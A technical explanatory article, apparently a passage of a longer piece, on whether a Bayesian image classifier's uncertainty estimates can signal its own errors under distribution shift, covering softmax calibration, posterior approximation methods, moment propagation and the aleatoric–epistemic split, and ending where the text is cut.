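# Can a Bayesian Classifier's Uncertainty Warn of Its Own Failures Under Distribution Shift?

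## Why a deployed classifier has to judge itself

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "dog", or a microscope image by tissue type. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers, or labels, for a set of examples. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on labelled examples kept out of training.

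Once the classifier is in use, its operators usually can't repeat that measurement because they don't have the labels. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) explain that a label may be expensive, need a person's time, or not exist yet. One of their models predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so for most patients the label arrives two weeks after the prediction. If a specialist did label every case promptly, there would be little reason to run the classifier.

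A classifier's test accuracy carries over to deployment only while the new data resemble the training data, and over time they often stop doing so. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the new data a distribution shift. Without labels, it can be hard to tell a shift that ruins a classifier's accuracy from one that does no harm.

The following sections examine a proposal to have the classifier output a measure of its uncertainty with each answer, and to use that measure when there is no label to check the answer against. Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, call this "self-assessment". When the uncertainty is high, the system withholds its decision and a person looks at the case. This works only to the extent that uncertainty is higher on the cases the classifier gets wrong.

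### What the output of a classifier means

An ordinary classifier already produces something that looks like a measure of confidence. For each class the network computes a raw score, which can be any number. A final step, the softmax function, turns these scores into positive values that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and rabbit are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier answers "cat". The 0.67 can be mistaken for a 67% chance that this answer is right.

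One problem with that reading is that the values must add up to 1 whatever the image shows. A classifier with only "cat" and "dog" on its list must divide the total between them, even for a picture of an airplane. It works as if no other classes existed, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the airplane may even get a confident "cat" if it has some feature that separates cats from dogs, although it looks like neither.

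A classifier's stated confidence may be wrong even on familiar images. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made miscalibration widely known. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. The larger networks of 2017 were more accurate but poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

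*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) updates that finding. It compares older and newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in a thousand classes, and finds the newer ones underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of about nine percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older, less accurate network had a gap of about four points. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so corrupting the photographs partly cancelled out the newer networks' underconfidence and improved their calibration. But when the researchers adapted several networks, including ConvNeXt, to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted those, the old pattern returned, and every network's calibration worsened as its errors increased. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet came from pretraining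 on vast amounts of similar pictures, which medical datasets rarely have.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about ReLU networks, a very common type that computes a function made of linear pieces. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor, which moves it far from the training data, brings the softmax value of some class as close to 1 as one likes. This happens because the input, once far enough out, stays on a single linear piece, so stretching it further also stretches the gaps between the raw scores. In the earlier example, scores of 10, 5 and 0 in place of 2, 1 and 0 would turn a 0.67 for "cat" into 0.99, with no new evidence about cats. A rule that rejects cases with low softmax confidence can't catch such inputs, because their confidence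 is close to 1.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values lie within fixed limits and can't be scaled up indefinitely. In practice, softmax does better than its reputation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected results on telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones by softmax confidence alone. The usual score for this task is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. They explain this by arguing that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to activate those features weakly or in odd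 combinations, which leaves the raw scores closer together.

A softmax value can be wrong as a probability and still useful for ranking cases from more to less doubtful, which is mostly what a review queue needs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that none of the published alternatives they tested beat simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of shifts. Any Bayesian method has to be judged against these baselines, which are fairly strong and require no extra computation, rather than against a classifier with no measure of confidence.

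### The Bayesian alternative

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that this ignores uncertainty about the weights. Many other sets might have fitted the training examples about as well, and they might give different answers on an input unlike those examples.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution given the training data is called the posterior, and it gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. To classify an image, one can in effect run many plausible networks, average their predictions to get the answer, and use how much the predictions differ as a measure of uncertainty.

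Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the hope with a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π. Inside that range, its predictions follow the wave with a narrow uncertainty band. Outside it, the band widens as the predictions drift away from the wave. A reader could therefore use the band's width to judge where to stop trusting the model, even without seeing the true curve.

Disagreement between plausible networks measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training examples would not remove it. Pearce and colleagues explain the difference with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty because the image itself is ambiguous. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty because the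 network was trained only on digits. A softmax layer can learn to represent aleatoric uncertainty, but ordinary training gives it no explicit way to represent epistemic uncertainty.

The Bayesian version still has the same list of classes. Its many networks each label the shirt as a 1 or a 7, and they can all give it the same label. Li and colleagues' central objection is that the uncertainty only concerns which known label fits, so it doesn't measure whether the input belongs to any of the classes.

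### How inputs change after deployment

"Distribution shift" covers several different kinds of change. The simplest is noise or corruption, as when a camera goes out of focus and the picture gets worse but its subject stays the same. Many experiments use corruption because researchers can produce it artificially, control how strong it is, and still know the right label. ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet in the study by Hekler and colleagues, has 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

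A new data source changes many small things at once. In Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides for detecting the spread of cancer, the hospitals differ in how they stain the tissue and record the image. The possible labels stay the same at a new hospital, so the classifier can still give the correct one, and a robust classifier might well do so. Both this kind of change and corruption are called covariate shift, because the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not.

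When an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts animals into apes and bears and then receives a meerkat. An ape of an unfamiliar breed differs from this case because "ape" is still correct. An input can also be much further from the training data, such as a photograph of a house number, and this is often easier to detect.

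Lastly, the right label for the same input can change. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a patient with a cough and cold-like symptoms, which usually suggest a cold but suggested COVID-19 during the pandemic. Valdenegro-Toro calls this label shift, but many other writers use that term for a change in how common each class is and would call this example concept shift.

This last change, whatever it is called, sets a hard limit on the proposal. A classifier's uncertainty depends on the input and the weights, so if neither has changed, the uncertainty stays the same, however wrong the answer has become. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels have a similar limit. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume that only the inputs have shifted and that the relation between input and label has not changed. For example, a monitor may detect that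 more people are coughing, but it cannot learn from the coughs alone what they now indicate.

### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see. Random noise of the same size tends to do far less harm because its direction isn't chosen to mislead the classifier.

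The experiments repeatedly use three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), shifts every pixel slightly, in one step, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

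Some attacks are harder to withstand than others. FGSM was built for speed, and *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it succeeds less often than other attacks when the permitted change is small. A detector that copes only with FGSM has therefore passed an easy test. Even so, FGSM was enough to discredit softmax confidence as a warning of errors. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

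### What a raised flag can mean

When a system flags a case because the classifier's uncertainty passes a limit, people read the flag as a sign that the input is unusual, that the answer is wrong, or that the model as a whole has got worse. These are separate claims, and an experiment that supports one may provide little evidence for the others.

A researcher can test whether uncertainty picks out unusual inputs by mixing images from two sources and checking whether the uncertainty scores separate them. The test doesn't require the correct class of any image. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty, so the network would have confidently classified those pictures as digits.

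Whether an answer is wrong depends on the classifier as well as the input, and testing for it requires a correct label for every test case. Jaeger and colleagues therefore separate the "outlier" label from the "failure" label, and they criticise a large body of research for stating failure detection as its goal but measuring outlier detection. A blurred photograph that the classifier still gets right is an outlier but not a failure. Many errors also happen on ordinary images, and the common test for outliers gives a method a better score for letting those errors through. High uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs that show several objects, so that more than one label is defensible. Uncertainty was much higher on these photographs than on other ImageNet images, although they came from the same collection as the training data. Uncertainty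 scores separated the ambiguous photographs from images truly foreign to the training data with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Deterioration is a drop in accuracy over many cases, so no single flag can establish it. A classifier that handles 1,000 cases a day at 95% accuracy makes about 50 mistakes a day. Flagging all 50 would be excellent failure detection, but it would not show a decline, because accuracy has not changed. If accuracy fell to 90%, the classifier would make about 100 mistakes a day, and a monitor would have to detect the increase without labels showing which answers were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues require an alarm when the inputs have changed and accuracy has dropped, but no alarm if accuracy has held despite the change, so a fair test must include harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

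According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), monitoring methods that use no labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by making assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. Because a shift can damage calibration, the paper's method collects a small number of true labels to correct the model's predictions.

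## How a Bayesian classifier measures its uncertainty

A flag is based on a number that the classifier computes for each input. To get that number from a Bayesian neural network, developers must approximate the posterior over the weights and then measure how much the classifier's output varies across it.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data. Before training, the developers choose a prior $p(\theta)$, often a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero for each weight, which favours small weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct labels of all the training examples. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

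$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is the average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

In practice, people compute the sum on the right. They draw $S$ sets of weights from the posterior, run the input through each of the $S$ networks, and average the softmax outputs.

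The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to calculate for any one set of weights. The denominator, $p(D)$, which statisticians call the evidence, is hard to calculate because it is the numerator added up over every possible setting of the weights. A grid with ten trial values for each of 100 weights would have $10^{100}$ points, and image classifiers have millions of weights. No formula gives the evidence directly, because the network is nonlinear. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes the two usual ways around the problem, which are to sample from the posterior without calculating the evidence, or to turn the calculation into an optimisation problem.

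The posterior can be pictured as a landscape in which low ground represents plausible weights. Ordinary training moves downhill and stops near the bottom of one valley, or basin. The landscape has many basins, and most of the approximations below explore only one.

### Approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to an exact answer. It treats a set of weights as the position of a particle on the landscape, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors from the finite steps. This check uses the posterior only as a ratio of two values, so the evidence cancels out. If the process runs long enough, the accepted positions are samples from the true posterior.

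Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for a modest image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training through the data. They presented HMC as a tool for studying the posterior, and explicitly not as a practical method. Even with this much computation, the sampling wasn't perfect. Separate runs agreed well on most predictions, but some weights still differed markedly.

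Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method that needs much less computation, adds random noise to the steps of ordinary training and keeps the weights it passes through as samples. It estimates each step from a small batch of examples and skips the accept-or-reject check, which biases its samples.

Variational inference takes the optimisation route. The developers pick a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$, typically an independent Gaussian for every weight, and adjust the means and variances until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual loss is

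$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when weights drawn from $q$ explain the training labels well. The right-hand term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Minimising the sum also minimises the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, because the two differ only by the log evidence, which doesn't depend on $q$. The choice of family limits the approximation, since a single Gaussian can't describe several basins at once.

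Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run of the same input gives a slightly different answer, and developers can treat those answers as samples. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used 50 runs per input, all on one trained network with a random selection of units switched off each time.

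The Laplace approximation also starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. The more sharply the loss curves, the more tightly the data constrain the weights and the smaller the variance. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too big to store for a large network, so many people apply the method only to the last layer. That can leave very little uncertainty in the model. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine approximations on classifying the sleep stages of rodents from electrical recordings. The last-layer Laplace network had the same accuracy and probability scores as the ordinary network, to every reported digit.

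SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. After the network has reached a good solution, training continues with steps large enough to keep the weights moving around the surrounding region of low loss. SWAG records these weights and uses their average and spread as the centre and width of the Gaussian.

A deep ensemble has no explicit posterior, so some researchers treat it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Developers train several networks separately from different random starting points, which tends to lead them to different basins, and then average their predictions. Izmailov and colleagues compared these predictions with those from HMC samples and found that ensembles came closer to HMC than standard variational inference did. Developers can also combine ensembles with SWAG by fitting a SWAG Gaussian around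 each network, a method called MultiSWAG.

| Method | Cost | Part of the posterior it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | Wide, irregular regions; in the long run, all of it |
| Variational inference | Two numbers per weight instead of one; usually several runs per prediction | One basin, as a Gaussian |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary training; often dozens of runs per prediction | Variations on one trained network |
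| Last-layer Laplace | Ordinary training plus a curvature calculation | The surroundings of one solution, in the last layer only |
| SWAG | Ordinary training plus an extra stretch; several runs per prediction | One basin, as a Gaussian |
| Deep ensemble | One full training and one run per member | Several basins, one point in each |

Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC networks were less accurate than deep ensembles on corrupted images, so a method closer to the true posterior is not necessarily safer to deploy.

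### Passing a mean and a covariance through the network

Most of these methods run each input several times and measure the spread of the answers. Moment propagation instead calculates the spread by describing the weights with a mean and a covariance (the variances, plus a measure of how each pair of values varies together) and working out how both change at every layer. Ahmed and colleagues use a version called variational density propagation, in which the weights have the Gaussian distribution of variational inference.

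Consider a layer that receives a vector of values $b$ with mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $\Sigma_b$. One of its units has a weight vector $w_i$ with mean $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, and outputs the product $d_i = w_i^\top b$. If the weights and the incoming values are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i] = m_i^\top \mu_b, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d_i) = \mu_b^\top \Sigma_i\, \mu_b + m_i^\top \Sigma_b\, m_i + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i \Sigma_b)$$

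In the variance, $\mu_b^\top \Sigma_i \mu_b$ is the uncertainty about this layer's own weights, scaled by the size of the incoming values. The term $m_i^\top \Sigma_b m_i$ is the uncertainty carried over from earlier layers. The trace term, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i \Sigma_b)$, arises because the weights and the incoming values both vary. In the first layer, the incoming values are the image's pixels, which have no variance, so only the first term remains. Two different units $i$ and $j$ also have a covariance, $m_i^\top \Sigma_b m_j$, because they share an uncertain input. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also linear and follow the same rules.

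These formulas are exact under the independence assumption. An activation function $f$, the nonlinear step after each linear one, is harder because it bends the distribution. Variational density propagation replaces the curve by its tangent at the mean, which is a first-order approximation:

$$\mu_a \approx f(\mu_z), \qquad \Sigma_a \approx \Sigma_z \odot \left(\nabla f(\mu_z)\,\nabla f(\mu_z)^\top\right)$$

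Here $z$ is the activation's input, $a$ is its output, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. For a single unit, this means multiplying the variance by the square of the activation's slope. The common ReLU activation leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is either 1 or 0.

The softmax at the end gets the same treatment. Its slopes form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, which holds the rate at which each output changes with each raw score:

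$$\mu_y \approx \text{softmax}(\mu_d), \qquad \Sigma_y \approx J\,\Sigma_d\,J^\top$$

In a small example network, the input is 2 and the first weight has mean 0.5 and variance 0.1. The first unit then has mean $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and variance $2^2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. The mean is positive, so the ReLU leaves the mean and variance unchanged. The next weight has mean 1 and variance 0.2, so the raw score for "cat" has mean 1 and variance $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.68$, with the terms in the same order as in the formula. If the score for "dog" stays at 0, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. The slope of the softmax there is about 0.197, so the variance of that probability is $0.197^2 \times 0.68$, or about 0.026. The standard deviation is 0.16, computed in the same pass as the probability and without drawing any samples.

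The method still uses one Gaussian for the weights, so it covers only one basin, like any other variational method of that kind. Training also partly determines the predicted variance, because the loss of Ahmed and colleagues divides each squared error by that variance and adds a penalty for large variances. A network that often errs on some type of image can therefore lower its loss by giving those images a larger variance, even if the errors come from ambiguous labels rather than uncertainty about the weights.

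The tangent approximation is the crudest part of the calculation. Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that it may fail when the activation is strongly curved. They instead draw random values at each activation, pass them through the actual function, and compute the mean and covariance of the outputs. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they used 1,000 draws, a little under twice the number of values each filter produces. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the tangent method, rising from 96% to 97% on clean digits and from 81% to 83% under the stronger of two attacks.

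Their network still approximated the softmax with a tangent, which can produce impossible variances. In one of their examples, the network mistook a 2 for a 3 after an attack, and the variances printed for those two classes are 6.0 and 6.8. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The softmax flattens out near 0 and 1 but its tangent doesn't, so the formula treats the probability as if it could go far beyond both limits. The printed variance may still work as a warning, since it is much larger than on the clean digit.

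An analytic alternative exists as well. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact series for the covariance after an activation, on the assumption that the values going in are Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = c_{ij}\, g_i^{(1)} g_j^{(1)} + \frac{c_{ij}^2}{2!}\, g_i^{(2)} g_j^{(2)} + \frac{c_{ij}^3}{3!}\, g_i^{(3)} g_j^{(3)} + \dots$$

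Here $c_{ij}$ is the covariance between the inputs to units $i$ and $j$, and $g_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative of unit $i$'s average output with respect to the mean of its input. The series uses how the average output responds to a change in that mean, whereas the tangent uses only the slope at one point. For a ReLU whose input has mean −0.1 and variance 1, the tangent gives an output with mean 0 and variance 0, which hides real uncertainty, since the exact values are about 0.35 and 0.30.

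In a test on pairs of ReLU units, the largest error was 0.0004 with four terms of the series, compared with 0.116 for an earlier approximation. But when Wright and colleagues used the series to train small Bayesian networks, the results improved only modestly on average and sometimes got worse. The extra accuracy may not matter much when the Gaussian for the weights is itself a rough approximation.

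A single pass can also require a lot of computation. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the computation needed to draw $s$ samples grows with $s n^2$, while the computation needed to propagate a full covariance grows with $n^3$. For a layer of 1,000 units, one propagation takes very roughly as much computation as 1,000 samples. Developers can avoid most of this computation by tracking only the variances, but then they lose the correlations between units.

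### Turning the spread into a number

Suppose $S$ samples of the weights assign the class "cat" the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_S$, with average $\bar p$. Predictive variance is the variance of those probabilities. Moment propagation estimates it directly, and the other methods calculate it from their samples.

Predictive entropy depends only on the average. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes, and in bits it is

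$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both classes are equally probable.

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual samples. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual reading of this subtraction:

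$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If we knew the right weights, the only uncertainty left would be the uncertainty within a single network's prediction, which is the aleatoric part. Averaging over networks adds uncertainty when they disagree, and this added part is epistemic. The mutual information measures it, and is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

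Take one image for which three weight samples give "cat" the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another for which they give 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The average is 0.5 both times, so anything based on the average alone treats the two images as equally doubtful. Variance can be split in the same way as entropy. If the label counts as 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", its variance is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s(1-p_s) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s-\bar p)^2$$

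and the last term is the predictive variance.

| | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (total) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the samples (aleatoric) | 1 bit | about 0.39 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | about 0.61 bits |
| Variance of the label (total) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of $p_s(1-p_s)$ (aleatoric) | 0.25 | about 0.09 |
| Predictive variance (epistemic) | 0 | about 0.16 |

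*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a comparison with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. The networks that all answer 0.5 are like this forecaster. The other three are more like forecasters with too little data, two of whom have jumped to opposite conclusions. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for ensembles and points out that the two situations can call for very different decisions. In an example from De Jong and colleagues, a person may well recognise an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the classifier. If something blocks the view, a person can't identify the object either, so it makes sense to take another picture.

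Whether variance or entropy is the right measure of total uncertainty depends on how errors are penalized. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the measure from the penalty. Squared error leads to variance, and the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer leads to entropy.

Mutual information is an odd measure of ignorance, because it can be lower for a model that has ruled out less. A model that treats every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible represents complete ignorance about the image, yet its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. A model that gives equal weight to "certainly a cat" and "certainly a dog" scores the full 1 bit, although it has ruled out everything in between. This is what Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) mean in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine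 Learning* when they say that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. Variance ranks the two models in the same order, so the same objection applies to it.

Another desirable property, according to Sale and colleagues, is that epistemic uncertainty stays the same when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. Variance has this property, but mutual information does not. Two networks that predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a predictive variance of 0.01, as do two that predict 0.8 and 1.0, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second. A limit on mutual information therefore allows more disagreement when the probabilities are near 0.5 than when they are near 0 or 1.

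### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty come apart

The two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in the example because it starts from known probabilities. A real network has to estimate both the uncertainty from noise in the data and the uncertainty from limited knowledge using the same examples, and researchers disagree about whether the two estimates measure different things. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the estimates interact and that ensembles separated them best.

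In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made the strongest case against splitting the entropy into two parts. They computed both parts for twelve methods on ImageNet and ranked the images by each. The two rankings were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. When both parts rank the images in nearly the same order, separating them adds little information.

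Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, which gives a network fewer of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a score measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. They concluded that the fault lies with the formulas that split the entropy, not with ImageNet.

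De Jong and colleagues test the two estimates by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and watching both. Varying the share of the data used for training from 1% to 100% should change the epistemic estimate but not the aleatoric one. Scrambling a growing share of the training labels should do the reverse. They reject correlation between the estimates as a test because two accurate estimates should rise together if difficult images really are both ambiguous and unfamiliar.

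With a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate worked as intended. It closely followed the amount of data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of scrambled labels. The aleatoric estimate responded to scrambled labels, but it also followed the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.947 where there should have been almost none. The epistemic estimate is the more useful of the two for a system that sends unfamiliar cases to a person.

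That result may depend on how developers train the ensemble. When de Jong and colleagues started every member from the same pretrained weights and adapted it to CIFAR-10, the members hardly disagreed. The little epistemic uncertainty that remained followed the scrambled labels, with a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.312 for an ensemble trained from scratch. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the earlier conclusion, because Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks for ImageNet. The finding is also a problem in practice, because adapting a pretrained network is the usual way to build a classifier when data are scarce. The test also compares averages over whole datasets, whereas a review queue requires decisions about single images. An estimate that separates the two kinds of uncertainty well on average might still confuse them for an individual image.

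Bickford Smith and colleagues think the argument is partly about words, and that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. Most people want the epistemic part to measure how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. Mutual information only estimates that amount, and it relies on the network's current estimate of how noisy the data are. After too little training, that noise estimate can be badly wrong, which makes the mutual information estimate badly wrong too.

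Judging how good the estimates are requires cases where the right answer is known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built such cases by keeping the inputs of 13 real data tables and generating the outcomes from random functions with a known amount of noise. This let them calculate the correct posterior and compare 17 methods with it. Mucsányi co-wrote the paper, and its conclusion is milder than the one from 2024.

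The true posterior variance and the true noise had a correlation of 0.42. For most methods, the estimates were only slightly more entangled than that, with an excess of 0.08 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.15 for SWAG, while a deep ensemble's estimates were slightly less entangled. But low entanglement didn't mean that a method was accurate. The correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty, defined more strictly to include the model's own error, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The experiments covered only the prediction of numerical values, so they can't show that classifiers behave the same way.

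The stricter sense matters for detecting failures. Wizgall and colleagues ask how far the deployed model's prediction is likely to be from the truth, which includes any systematic error in the model. The spread of a posterior leaves that error out. If a network is too simple for its task, its plausible weights can all give the same bad answer, which makes its predictive variance small. All 17 methods matched the variance of the correct posterior better than the stricter measure.

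Splitting the entropy has so far helped little on a practical classification task. In the study by Sørensen and colleagues, two people independently labelled some of the rodent recordings, and the places where they disagreed are a natural test for aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric part was not consistently better than the total entropy at identifying those places, and the epistemic part was generally worse than both.

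## When uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs and when it stays low

A review queue needs uncertainty to rise when an input lies outside what the training data covered, but it doesn't need a clean split between kinds of uncertainty. A theorem guarantees this rise for one simple model. Deep networks differ from that model in several ways, each of which can keep the uncertainty low or make the answer unreliable.

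### Linear regression, where the idea provably works

Bayesian linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, plus noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma$, and the variance of a new prediction has a simple formula:

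$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \sigma^2 + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The aleatoric part is the noise $\sigma^2$, which is the same for every input. The epistemic part, $x^\top \Sigma x$, depends on where the input lies. For example, if $\alpha^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ and the squares of the training inputs along one direction add up to 99, the variance of the corresponding weight falls to $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. If every training input is zero along a second, perpendicular direction, the variance of that weight stays at its prior value of 1. An input three units out along the first direction then has an epistemic variance of $3^2 \times 0.01 = 0.09$, compared with $3^2 \times 1 = 9$ for an input three units out along the second.

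Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the average prediction doesn't change when an input moves in a direction the training data doesn't cover, because the prior for that direction's weight is centred on zero. The prediction is as good as before and the uncertainty is much higher, which is what one would want from a warning.

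However, $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the labels, so scrambling every training label would not change $x^\top \Sigma x$ for any input. Even in this ideal case, the epistemic term shows that an input is unusual, not that the answer is wrong.

### Weights that the training data never touched

A deep Bayesian network also keeps the prior in directions that the data didn't cover, but this can make its predictions worse. The simplest example is MNIST, where some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. A first-layer weight attached to a dead pixel is multiplied by zero, so it never affects the network's output during training.

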